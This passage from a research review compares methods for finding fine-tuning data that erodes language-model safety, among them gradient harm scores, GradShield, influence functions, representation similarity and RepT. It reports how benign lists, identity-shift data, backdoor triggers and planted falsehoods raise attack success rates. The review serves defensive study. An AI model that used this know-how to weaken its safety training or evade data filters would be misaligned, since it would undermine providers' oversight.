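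Something like this seems to happen with real data. He and colleagues ranked the examples in each dataset with and without the safe reference set, fine-tuned the model on the 100 highest-scoring or 100 lowest-scoring examples, and tested it on 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the ASR below is the share graded 5, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | ASR, Alpaca | ASR, Dolly |
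|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 highest, both reference sets | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 lowest, both reference sets | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| 100 highest, harmful set only | 46.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 lowest, harmful set only | 53.1% | 47.9% |

With both reference sets, the 100 highest-scoring Alpaca examples did as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which gave an ASR of 65.8%. The ranking failed with the harmful set alone: the Alpaca examples least similar to harmful ones did slightly more damage than the most similar, and on Dolly the ranking was reversed. He and colleagues suspect that factors other than similarity to harmful examples can also raise the ASR. One may be the effect on refusals. A harmful answer and a refusal are both fluent English replies to the same request, so an example whose gradient is unlike a harmful answer's may also be unlike a refusal's, and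 training on it would then make refusals less likely. Including the safe reference set in the score accounts for this effect.

Even the full method was less reliable on Dolly, where the lowest-scoring examples did more damage than random ones. The results there also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points for the highest-scoring examples.

Guo and colleagues found that examples with little gradient conflict still did great damage. For one of their two rankings, they used a version of He and colleagues' method that, as they describe it, compared each example only with harmful ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two further-aligned versions of it, fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict gave an attack success rate of 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Avoiding the harmful direction therefore somewhat reduced the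 loss of safety but was far from enough to prevent it. A ranking that also used safe references might have done better.

### What the high-scoring examples have in common

Most people who read the high-scoring examples would see nothing wrong with them. Of the top 100 in Alpaca, 45 asked for a list, such as exercises to improve concentration. When He and colleagues used hate speech instead of illegal activities as the harmful reference, 32 of the top 100 involved mathematics or unit conversions. In about half of the top examples from Dolly, the answer began as a list.

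He et al. then tested whether these formats were responsible. They took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, in some cases just by adding "1." at the start. The ASR after fine-tuning rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Lists probably teach the model to begin with something other than an apology, even when it should refuse. This is probably the paper's best evidence for the gradient view, because the scores led the researchers to a cause of safety erosion that a search for toxic content would miss, and an experiment that didn't use gradients confirmed it. However, a provider that knows about lists can find them without computing gradients, and an alarm that goes off whenever a customer uploads lists or arithmetic would bother many honest customers.

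On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores distinguished riskier examples from safer ones within a single kind of data. Training on 100 random problems gave an ASR of 41.0%, compared with 53.4% for the 100 highest-scoring problems and 19.4% for the 100 lowest-scoring. This suggests that a provider could sometimes remove the riskiest examples and leave the customer with a useful file. He and colleagues consider the loss of usefulness small, but none of the models learned much, so the comparison is not very informative. Accuracy was 18.4% before fine-tuning, 21.0% after training on the random or highest-scoring problems, and 19.2% after training on the lowest-scoring ones.

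He and colleagues also tested comparing examples by the model's representations, its internal activations at the last token of each answer. These take less computation than gradients because they need only a forward pass. On Alpaca, the 100 examples whose representations were most similar to harmful ones gave an ASR of 71.0%, slightly above the gradient method. On Dolly, the ASR was only 31.8%, and on GSM8K the ranking was reversed, with an ASR of 18.3% for the most similar problems and 47.3% for the least similar. Examples with similar representations need not change the model's weights in similar ways. However, the comparison slightly favors the gradient method, because only that method used a safe reference set.

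Scores from one model are somewhat useful for others. The Alpaca examples that scored highest on Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the ASR of Llama-2-13B-Chat to 61.8%, compared with 28.8% for random examples. The gap was smaller for models from other families or generations, at 43.3% against 25.9% for Llama-3-8B and 48.8% against 34.2% for Gemma-7B. A provider might therefore save money by scoring data on a smaller version of the model it sells.

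The choice of reference examples matters more than one would expect from the formula. In a smaller test, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 54.8% with ten harmful references but only 17.1% with five. In the main test, using references about hate speech instead of illegal activities reduced the ASR from 66.5% to 40.2%. He and colleagues suggest that references from a single category work better than a mixture because their average is less noisy, but a provider would still have to choose the category without knowing anything about the customer.

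The similarities are also tiny. The lists averaged 0.05 similarity to the harmful examples, while random examples averaged about −0.04. Gradients with billions of entries are usually close to perpendicular, so the scores rank examples by small differences, and small changes in the method can reorder them. In a later comparison across several models, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* found the rankings much less reliable.

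### Repairing a job that fails its safety test

He and colleagues show that gradient scores can locate damaging examples, but a provider also needs to decide when to compute the scores and how high is too high. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, propose a complete procedure for a fine-tuning service:

1. Fine-tune the model on the customer's whole file.
2. Test the finished model for safety. If it passes, release it to the customer and stop.
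3. If it fails, return to the original model and compute a harm score for each example in the file.
4. Set a threshold from the distribution of the scores and remove the examples above it.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the remaining examples, then test it for safety and for performance on the customer's task.
6. If the new model is still unsafe, lower the threshold and try again. If it is safe but performs the task badly, raise the threshold. Reject the job after a set number of attempts.

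In this procedure, an ordinary safety test determines whether a job is dangerous, and the gradients then identify which examples to remove. A customer whose model passes the test never has any data removed, even if the file is full of lists. But GradShield can repair only the problems that the test detects, and Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude some kinds of hidden behaviour that a test could miss. A test that measures only the ASR could also miss emergent misalignment.

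The harm score relies on the opening of the response, like He and colleagues' method, but uses a single token. For one harmful request, Hu and colleagues define the model's safety as

S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

A logit is the number a model gives each possible next token before converting these numbers into probabilities. "I" usually begins a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that", and "Sure" usually begins a compliant answer. Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most likely first token on every harmful request for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and on about 85% of requests for Qwen2.5-7B. Within about 10 to 25 steps of training on data that included harmful examples, "Sure" had almost completely replaced "I". The ASR can't serve as S because it comes from counting answers and so has no gradient, whereas the difference between two logits does.

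The harm score of an example x is

H(x) = g(∇L_x(θ₀)) · ∇S(θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original model's weights, ∇L_x is the gradient of the loss on the customer's example, and ∇S is the gradient of the safety score. The function g is whatever the optimiser does to a gradient before using it. Training moves the weights by −η g(∇L_x), so S changes by approximately −η times the harm score H(x). A positive harm score means training on the example would make the model less safe.

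In the toy model, with "Sorry" in place of "I", S equals −w₁ for the second request, so the gradient of S is (−1, 0). Its dot product with job A's gradient, (−0.3, −0.4), is 0.3, so a training step on job A with a learning rate of 1 should lower S by 0.3. The drop is exactly 0.3 because S is a linear function of the weights in this model. Job B's harm score is −0.3, and its training raises S by 0.3.

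This score is closely related to the one with two reference sets. The difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so S equals the loss on the one-token answer "Sure" minus the loss on the one-token answer "I". The gradient of S is therefore the gradient of a tiny harmful reference minus the gradient of a tiny safe one. GradShield includes the contrast that He and colleagues found essential, but needs only one harmful request. When Hu and colleagues scored 500 examples using one request at a time, the scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine other requests. Unlike the earlier method, the formula doesn't divide by the norm of the customer's gradient, so unusually short answers could still get extreme scores.

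Hu and colleagues justify the score with a theorem about leaving out one example. They define an example's ideal harm score, H*(x), as the average safety of models trained without it minus the average safety of models trained with it. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model for every example in the file. The theorem gives an approximation:

H*(x) = η E[g(∇L_x(θ)) · ∇S(θ)] + O(nη²)

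where E means an average over the harmful test requests and over the weights that the model passes through during training, and n is the number of training steps. The last term is an error that grows in proportion to n and to the square of the learning rate. The theorem assumes that S has a gradient, that the size of each update (before the learning rate scales it) has an upper limit, and that the learning rate is small and constant.

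The proof compares two runs that see the same examples in the same order, except that one also includes x at a random point. The extra step directly changes S by the amount the one-step calculation predicts. It also shifts the weights slightly, which slightly changes the effect of every later step. There are up to n of these later changes, each on the order of η², and together they give the error term.

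The theorem supports the method less strongly than it may appear. It averages over the whole training run and many harmful requests, whereas the practical score uses only the original weights and one request. The error term also contains a constant that depends on how quickly the gradients change, and the paper doesn't estimate it. Nor does the theorem cover runs where the learning rate changes during training, as it does in many real jobs.

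Leaving out one example is also an odd way to define harm when a file contains many similar examples. Garima and colleagues point out that deleting one of several copies may change nothing, even if the copies together have a large effect. If 100 harmful examples have made a model fully compliant, removing any one would barely matter, so all of them would have ideal scores near zero. Hu and colleagues avoid this in practice by scoring every example on the original model, which still refuses harmful requests. When they tried scoring with models already trained on harmful data, the filter stopped working as those models became less safe. A provider should therefore not use the failed model from step 1 to find out what went wrong.

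Step 4 needs a threshold, and a fixed one would not suit every customer's data. GradShield fits a single bell curve to the scores, then a combination of two. If the combination fits much better, the file probably contains two kinds of example, and the threshold is the highest score in the lower group. Otherwise, the threshold is two standard deviations above the average. For 1,000 scores that followed a bell curve exactly, that rule would remove about 23 examples.

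### How well the repair works

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of summarising conversations, mixed with 100 harmful examples. The harmful examples were openly harmful questions and answers in one version, and milder material from Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke a model in another. A third version used "identity-shift" examples, which resemble the conversations about obedience that every text check in the 2023 study had missed. Hu and colleagues compared GradShield with two text filters (OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard) and with SafeInstr, which adds 100 examples of safe behaviour to the customer's file. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning.

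| Defence | Openly harmful data | Milder data | Identity-shift data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI moderation | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| SafeInstr | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

GradShield was the only method that worked well in all three cases. It also preserved the customer's intended improvement from fine-tuning. With openly harmful data, the score for summaries rose from 0.34 before fine-tuning to 0.53, the same as without any defence.

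Gradients had only a small advantage over text on openly harmful data, because Llama Guard had already reduced the ASR to 7%. Their advantage was much larger on the identity-shift data, where Llama Guard left the ASR at 53% and OpenAI's service left it at 29%. This is what we would expect if gradients detect an effect on the model that the text does not reveal. SafeInstr came fairly close to the gradient method on the identity-shift data without removing any examples, so a provider might not need gradients to deal with such data.

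Hu and colleagues measured the ASR by looking for refusal phrases in the answers to 100 harmful questions, which can count a confused or evasive reply as compliance. When GPT-4.1 instead graded answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), GradShield still reduced the average from 4.96 to 1.04 for openly harmful data and from 3.75 to 1.01 for identity-shift data.

Filtering also worked on other models and tasks. On three more open models, the ASR after filtering was 0% or 1%, compared with 96% to 99% without a defence. When the customer's task was news classification, school mathematics or science questions, the ASR after filtering was at most 5%. Performance fell slightly on the science questions, from 97% to 94% on the easier set and from 81% to 79% on the harder one.

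The researchers had added a separate batch of harmful or obedience-training examples to each of these files. In such a file, the scores are likely to form two groups, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. None of the experiments resembled the Alpaca run that weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the whole file was harmless and the damage may have come from many examples that each contributed a little. He and colleagues' results suggest that gradient scores are still informative in that case, since the lowest-scoring Alpaca examples did hardly any damage. But removing about 2% of such a file might not be enough to make the model pass.

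GradShield also became less effective as the share of harmful data rose. Hu and colleagues kept the file at 1,000 examples and varied the mixture:

| Harmful share of the file | ASR, no defence | ASR after one round of filtering | ASR after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

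When 90% of the examples were harmful, the first round of filtering achieved almost nothing, and the second still left a model that complied with a quarter of harmful requests. A threshold based on the distribution of scores works best when few examples are harmful. This failure should matter less to a provider than the table might suggest, because the model would presumably fail the safety test again. The provider could then filter the file once more or reject it, which would be fair to the customer given how much of the file is harmful.

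Computing the harm scores takes about as long as one epoch of training, because each example needs one forward and one backward pass. Hu and colleagues measured this on a single graphics card with batches of four examples. For a four-epoch job, scoring therefore adds about 25% to the computation. The gradient of S stays the same for the whole file, so the provider can compare each example's gradient with it immediately instead of storing every example's gradient.

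The full repair takes more computation than that. The provider has already trained the failed model for four epochs, and after scoring the file it must train for almost another four on the filtered data. The total is close to nine epochs instead of four, plus at least one more safety test, and each further round of filtering adds another training run. Jobs that pass at step 2 need only the test in addition to normal training. Hu and colleagues expect failures to be rare among honest customers and argue that an attacker who uploads heavily contaminated data would bear the extra cost, but this would be true only if the provider charged for the repeated training.

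## The case against influence estimates

GradShield's harm score is a simple influence estimate, an approximation of how a model's behaviour would differ if the provider had left one example out of training. Critics of influence estimates accept that training on one example changes the model's answers to others, but they doubt that anyone can measure this change well enough, in a model with billions of weights, to find the few examples that matter. In their view, the more faithful estimates can take more computing than the fine-tuning itself, and those that take less are too noisy to trust. They argue that a provider would find as much harmful data, or more, by running a text classifier or comparing examples by the model's internal activations.

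### What an influence function estimates

Most of these methods descend from the influence function, a statistical tool from the 1970s. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, give the standard derivation. Suppose that training on N examples has brought the weights to θ*, where the average loss is at its minimum. Now give example k slightly more importance by adding ε times its loss to the average. The minimum moves by a small amount Δθ. The gradient must be zero at the new minimum, and it is approximately HΔθ + ε∇L_k(θ*), so

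Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L_k(θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. Leaving the example out corresponds to ε = −1/N. The loss on some other text t, such as a harmful answer, would then change by about

(1/N) ∇L_t(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇L_k(θ*)

If this number is positive, the harmful answer would have been less likely without the example.

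Apart from H⁻¹ and the constant in front, this is the dot product from the previous section. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. For example, a model might have two weights, with the average loss having a second derivative of 4 along the first and 1 along the second. One training example has the gradient (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and the harmful answer has (1, 1). Each training example's dot product with the harmful answer is 1. With the inverse Hessian, the first example scores 0.25 and the second still scores 1. The loss on the other training examples rises faster when the first weight changes, so a single example cannot move that weight as far.

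The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. Even a LoRA that trains 262,000 numbers for one matrix would need about 69 billion entries, so every practical method simplifies:

- TracIn and LESS drop the Hessian and compare the gradients directly.
- DataInf inverts a separate matrix for each example and averages the inverses, which is much easier than inverting the average. The two results can differ. For curvatures of 1 and 4, the inverse of the average is 0.4, while the average of the inverses is 0.625.
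- EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, and assumes that the activations entering a layer are uncorrelated with the gradients coming back through it. Two small matrices can then stand in for each layer's part of the Hessian. For a square layer with 4,096 rows, they hold about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion.

In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for influence estimation methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) timed several methods on about 10,000 training conversations. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B took roughly 4 hours on one graphics card. Scoring the data took 1.25 hours with plain dot products, 2.5 with LESS, 10 with DataInf and 12 with EK-FAC. On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning took 24 hours and LESS took 9, while DataInf and EK-FAC needed too many resources to run.

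The extra computing did not always help, even on the task Xia and colleagues designed LESS for. Jiao and colleagues used LESS to choose 5% of a large instruction collection for training Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting models scored 60.0 on general knowledge, 59.5 on mathematics and 64.2 on reasoning, compared with averages of 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6 for random selection. A method that compared activations did better than LESS on all three tests and used about half as much computing. The benchmark ran LESS with one checkpoint instead of several, which may have weakened it somewhat.

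### Twenty harmful examples in a file of 250

Li and colleagues' main safety test resembles a provider's problem on a small scale. They mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones from Alpaca, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct on the mixture. Both models went from almost never complying with harmful requests to complying about 90% of the time. They then took new harmful requests with harmful answers and used each method to estimate which training examples had contributed most.

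The paper compared three gradient methods with representation similarity, which compares the model's activations at the last token of each text. One of the three, LiSSA, approximates the effect of the inverse Hessian by repeated correction. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was harmful, and what share of the top 20 were harmful. A random ranking would score 8% on both.

| Method | Llama-2, top example | Llama-2, top 20 | Mistral, top example | Mistral, top 20 |
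|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, no Hessian | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| DataInf | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Representation similarity | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |

Representation similarity was clearly the best method, but the figures for the top example overstate how well it works. A provider cleaning a file needs to find all the harmful examples. The top 20 contained about ten of them on Llama-2 and only about three on Mistral, which is twice what chance would give.

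The gradient results on Llama-2 are also odd. Noise alone would put a harmful example first about 8% of the time, but the observed rate was only 0.1%. Something must have repeatedly pushed harmless examples to the top. For example, both the dot product and LiSSA ranked an explanation of linear regression first for a question about insider trading.

When half the file was harmful, the gradient methods ranked a harmful example first in 82.5% to 95% of cases, so they do detect some signal. They also worked fairly well when the file contained one backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests. On Llama-2, they picked an example with the right phrase 72% to 73% of the time. With five different phrases in the file, this fell to 26% to 43%, while representation similarity stayed at 100%.

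Li and colleagues also trained new models on only the examples that each method had rated most influential. This test is harder for defenders of gradients to dismiss because it measures the effect of the data. Examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models on two tasks, recognising emotions and transforming sentences. On the third, simple arithmetic, all the methods did about equally well. However, none of these tasks concerned safety.

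### Three explanations, and a fourth

One of the three reasons Li and colleagues give for the failure is approximation error. To make the Hessian invertible, these methods add a small number λ, known as damping, to each entry on its diagonal. Li and colleagues argue that when the loss curves in only a few directions, (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, with an error of about ‖H‖/λ². The correction would then multiply every score by the same constant and leave the ranking unchanged. The near-identical results for LiSSA and the plain dot product fit this account.

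Replacing the damped inverse Hessian with I/λ is accurate only if the curvature is small compared with the damping λ, and having few curved directions does not guarantee that. With λ = 0.1 and a curvature of 10, the damped inverse in that direction is about 0.1, but I/λ would give 10. DATE-LM provides a more direct test. On Llama-3.2-1B, plain gradient dot products had an average AUPRC of 0.550 when ranking unsafe examples above harmless ones. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian fairly carefully, raised this to 0.609. Dividing the gradients by their norms instead raised it to 0.686 without using a Hessian. Poor approximations of the Hessian therefore seem to be a minor part of the problem.

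The point at which the researchers computed the gradients may also explain the poor results. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but fine-tuning stops wherever the provider chooses, and a language model may have many minima. Li and colleagues followed several runs and found that the gradient methods were poor and unstable throughout, while representation similarity stayed accurate. They also trained on their mixed files for up to 50 epochs. By then a model has probably memorised the harmful examples, so their losses and gradients are tiny, and a harmless example that the model still predicts badly can easily outrank them.

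Jiao and colleagues found a similar problem with the reference set. Their gradient methods normally compared the training data with unsafe answers written in advance. When they used the fine-tuned model's own unsafe answers instead, the AUPRC of LESS on Pythia-1B, a small open model, fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one collection and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another, no better than chance in either case. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so their gradients may consist mostly of noise.

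This explanation holds up well, but its practical lesson is to compute gradients before fine-tuning, as He et al. and Hu et al. did.

Li and colleagues' last explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in the weights do not reliably correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmless data moved the weights a distance of 0.13 and changed the attack success rate by 0.24 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved them the same distance but changed the rate by 90.71 points. This is good evidence against using the distance as an alarm, but little evidence against influence functions, which depend on direction as well as distance.

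A weaker version of the objection still holds. An influence function predicts the loss on one particular text, but a provider wants to know what the model will do. The loss on a long harmful answer can fall without the model becoming any more likely to begin that answer. Hu and colleagues reduce this gap by measuring how likely "I" is relative to "Sure" as the first token.

In October 2025, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by the same researchers, traced much of the failure to a simpler cause, the bias towards short responses that LESS corrects. In a file with 250 harmful examples and 4,750 harmless ones, only 3.5% of TracIn's top ten were harmful on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Normalising the gradients layer by layer raised this to 63.5%, and LESS reached 90.4%. The 2024 comparison did not include LESS or any other normalised method, so its near-zero scores apply to versions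 that a provider should not use.

Even with normalisation, only 24% of the 250 examples that LESS ranked highest were harmful, and about 190 were not.

### When the file also contains refusals

Many benign fine-tuning files contain refusals to harmful requests, which developers add to keep a model safe. A monitor should flag harmful answers but not refusals to the same questions, a distinction that DATE-LM tests directly.

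Jiao and colleagues hid between 66 and 97 unsafe conversations among 10,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned a model on the whole file. They did this separately with unsafe conversations from ToxicChat, XSTest-response and JailbreakBench. The attribution methods received 10 to 30 more unsafe examples from the same collection as a reference set. In a second setting, they also added 66 to 121 conversations in which a prompt resembling the unsafe ones received a safe response, such as a refusal. The table gives the average AUPRC over the three collections. Random ranking would score about 0.01.

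| Method | Ordinary data | Refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (text classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Representation similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.234 |

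Adding refusals lowered the average score of every attribution method on all three models in the study. Representation similarity lost the most on Llama-3.1-8B, so its near-perfect score with ordinary data probably came partly from recognising the topic. The scores of the two best text classifiers hardly changed. A provider that deleted the wrongly flagged refusals would also remove examples that teach the model to be safe.

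This comparison may understate what gradients can do, because the attribution methods in DATE-LM compared each example only with harmful references, without the safe references that He and colleagues found essential. A refusal to a harmful request should be very similar to safe references, so subtracting that similarity should lower its score. It is unknown whether this would close the gap with WildGuard.

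WildGuard's scores also varied more between datasets than the averages suggest. With ordinary data, it scored 0.930 on XSTest-response, which its own developers created, but only 0.560 on ToxicChat. With refusals added, representation similarity on Llama-3.1-8B still beat it on ToxicChat, 0.602 to 0.551.

### Bad text and bad effects

Both the 2024 study and DATE-LM's detection test count an example as bad when its text is bad, which gives text classifiers an obvious advantage. The case for gradients rests on different data, namely lists and arithmetic that weaken refusals, or the identity-shift conversations that GradShield handled far better than text filters did. If a harmless-looking example from the ordinary conversations damages safety, a gradient method that correctly ranks it highly will score worse on these tests.

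Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, add that moderation classifiers work from a fixed list of harms and have no information about the training process. Developers have to retrain a classifier to cover a new kind of harm, whereas an attribution method needs only a few new reference examples.

DATE-LM includes a test that avoids the problem with labels. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and had GPT-4o grade its answers to unsafe prompts. They ran this test only without the added refusals. The table shows the ASR for Llama-3.1-8B.

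| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Without WildGuard's top 30 | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| Without representation similarity's top 30 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| Without any of the unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

LESS gave the lowest ASR of the filtering methods on all three collections, and did so on both smaller models as well. But on Llama-3.1-8B it was much worse than representation similarity at finding the labelled examples. Defenders of gradients would predict both results if text labels are an imperfect guide to what damages a model.

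The individual figures are very noisy, though. On ToxicChat, removing 30 examples with any of these methods appeared to make the model safer than removing all 97 unsafe ones. On JailbreakBench, removing 30 examples that were almost certainly unsafe appeared to make the model more dangerous. LESS probably has some real advantage, since it would be very unlikely to beat three rivals in all nine comparisons by luck alone, but the estimates of that advantage's size are unreliable. When Jiao and colleagues used the average grade instead of the share of worst grades, LESS came first or tied for first in only six of the nine comparisons.

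DATE-LM favours gradients more clearly in a test unrelated to safety. The researchers planted false facts in the training data, for example by replacing "Italy" with "Canada" in some of the answers, and chose test questions to which the fine-tuned model always gave the planted falsehood. For each method, they removed the ten training examples it ranked as most responsible for each falsehood, then retrained the model. Llama-3.1-8B still gave the false answer 27.3% of the time with a keyword search, 20.2% with representation similarity and 1.0% with gradient cosine. Similar wording was a poor guide to the cause because examples with the true answer looked much like those with the false one. The advantage was smaller on Llama-3.2-1B (28.3% against 10.2%) and almost vanished on Pythia-1B (13.3% against 12.7%).

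### Taking gradients of activations

A method can use both activations and gradients, so the contrast between them is partly artificial. Li and colleagues' 2025 paper introduces representation-gradient tracing (RepT), which takes the gradient with respect to the model's activations instead of its weights and so needs far fewer numbers.

For each example, RepT records two vectors from one layer of the model. One is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, which indicates how the model would have to change to begin that answer. RepT joins the two vectors end to end and compares examples by cosine similarity. It chooses the layer whose activations differ most from the previous layer's, or the last layer if none stands out.

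RepT's combination of activation and gradient could in principle separate a harmful answer from a refusal of the same request. Their prompt activations are identical, but their gradients should point in different directions. If the gradients were exactly opposite and as long as the activation, the refusal's similarity to the harmful answer would be 0. If they were opposite but only a tenth as long as the activation, the similarity would be 0.98, and RepT would confuse the two responses. Li and colleagues found that the two vectors together worked better than either alone, so the gradient seems to contribute, but they did not test RepT on a file with added refusals.

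On the file with 250 harmful examples among 5,000, RepT was almost perfect. The table shows how well each method ranked the harmful examples, as AUPRC over the top of the ranking:

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.086 | 0.116 | 0.222 |
| DataInf | 0.020 | 0.053 | 0.140 |
| TracIn | 0.117 | 0.261 | 0.172 |
| LESS | 0.591 | 0.728 | 0.642 |
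| RepT | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

RepT also scored 1.000 on a backdoor test, where LESS scored at most 0.113. RepT's scores ranged from 0.932 to 0.998 for planted factual errors.

RepT also used less time and storage on Llama-2-7B with LoRA. It took 0.37 hours and stored 14 kilobytes per example, compared with 0.56 hours and 32 kilobytes for LESS and more than 20 hours for the full influence function. When training updated all the model's weights, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140. On a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA, the two took about the same time, but 98.5% of RepT's top 100 examples were harmful, compared with 38% for LESS.

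These results show that activation gradients avoid most of the noise in weight gradients, but not that a provider needs RepT. The harmful examples were openly harmful and stood out from the ordinary Alpaca data. The comparison also left out text classifiers and plain representation similarity, a method that did very well in the team's earlier paper.

Denoised attribution addresses a different source of noise, the harmless words that make up most of a harmful answer. A method that averages over the whole text mainly picks up ordinary English. Suppose that 5 tokens in a 100-token answer have activations pointing in a harmful direction and the other 95 point in a neutral direction at right angles to it. The average then has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with a neutral text. Discarding nine tenths of the neutral tokens would lower the similarity to about 0.88 and make the harmful answer much easier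 to distinguish. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* applies this idea to both the training examples and the unsafe references. It reports significant improvements for attribution methods in filtering jailbreak data and detecting gender bias. He and colleagues' ten-token window is a cruder way to reduce the same noise.

### Attribution to a concept

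Some of the 2026 work replaces the reference answer with a direction inside the model that stands for a trait, such as malice. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that a single reference answer draws attention to its wording. If the reference mentions tax, an influence function may favour training examples about tax. Their score is

∇f_v(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L_k

where f_v(x) measures how strongly the model's activations on a test input x point in the chosen direction v. The score estimates how much training example k strengthens the trait. Researchers can find such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations.

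This takes as long as an ordinary influence function, about 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, but Kowal and colleagues derive two shortcuts by removing terms from the formula. The projection difference, which takes 142 seconds, measures how far the customer's answer points in the direction v and subtracts the same measurement for the answer the original model would have given. The vector filter skips the subtraction and takes 57 seconds.

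Subtracting the original model's score can change how examples rank. Suppose a customer's file contains a villain's speech that scores 3.0 for malice, and the original model would have written one that scores 2.8. Training on the speech should change the model little. Training on a piece of spiteful advice that scores 1.5 should change it much more if the original model would have given advice that scores 0.1. The vector filter ranks the speech higher, while the projection difference ranks the advice higher.

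Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four kinds of data that cause emergent misalignment: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model and measured how malicious it had become, so the results did not depend on labels. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets with Qwen2.5-7B, and the shortcuts often matched ordinary influence functions. Training on the whole insecure-code dataset gave a malice score of about 1%, but training on a small subset that the attribution methods rated most influential gave about 10%. Some insecure programs evidently make the model much more malicious than others do, and labeling them all as equally bad would hide this.

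The shortcuts also worked on OpenAssistant, a real conversation dataset that nobody had deliberately poisoned. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest made the model as good at following instructions as training on everything, with a substantially lower malice score. However, Kowal and colleagues found that the full gradient methods were more reliable when the fine-tuning data differed greatly from the situations used to test the model. Providers often face this difference, since a customer's file may be about accounting while the safety test is about weapons.

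*Probe based data attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, supports the critics more directly. Goodfire studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model that learned to comply with some harmful requests during preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Removing the examples that a probe flagged and retraining reduced this behaviour by 63% without harming general performance. The probe method did better than the gradient methods and language-model judges it was compared with, at a tenth of the cost once the probe was ready. Swapping the better and worse answers in the flagged pairs reduced the behaviour by 78%, which suggests that many pairs had the wrong answer marked as better.

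Ordinary training data caused the harm in that study, and Goodfire measured success by retraining, so the usual complaint about text labels does not apply. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* also uses activations, from the layers most sensitive to safety, to find damaging examples in seemingly benign datasets. Activations are therefore an alternative to weight gradients even on data that looks harmless. But a probe has to be trained for a particular behaviour, and Goodfire already knew which one it was looking for.

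## The case for judging the whole job and the finished model

Most of the methods so far score each training example separately, based on its text, its gradient or the activations it produces. Some researchers think the provider should instead examine the whole job, including the finished model, because a training file can teach a model something that none of its examples contains.

### Lessons that no single example contains

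*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives a harmless example. Models trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A single head is 1.4 times as likely from this coin as from a fair one, which is almost no evidence of bias, so someone who checked the flips one at a time would find nothing unusual. But a file with 70 heads and 30 tails is about 3,700 times as likely from the biased coin.

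In this case the evidence accumulates, so adding up the scores would solve the problem. Gradient scores can be added too, because the effects of small training steps roughly add up. If 1,000 examples each lower the loss on a harmful answer by 0.003, the total fall is about 3, even though no single example stands out.

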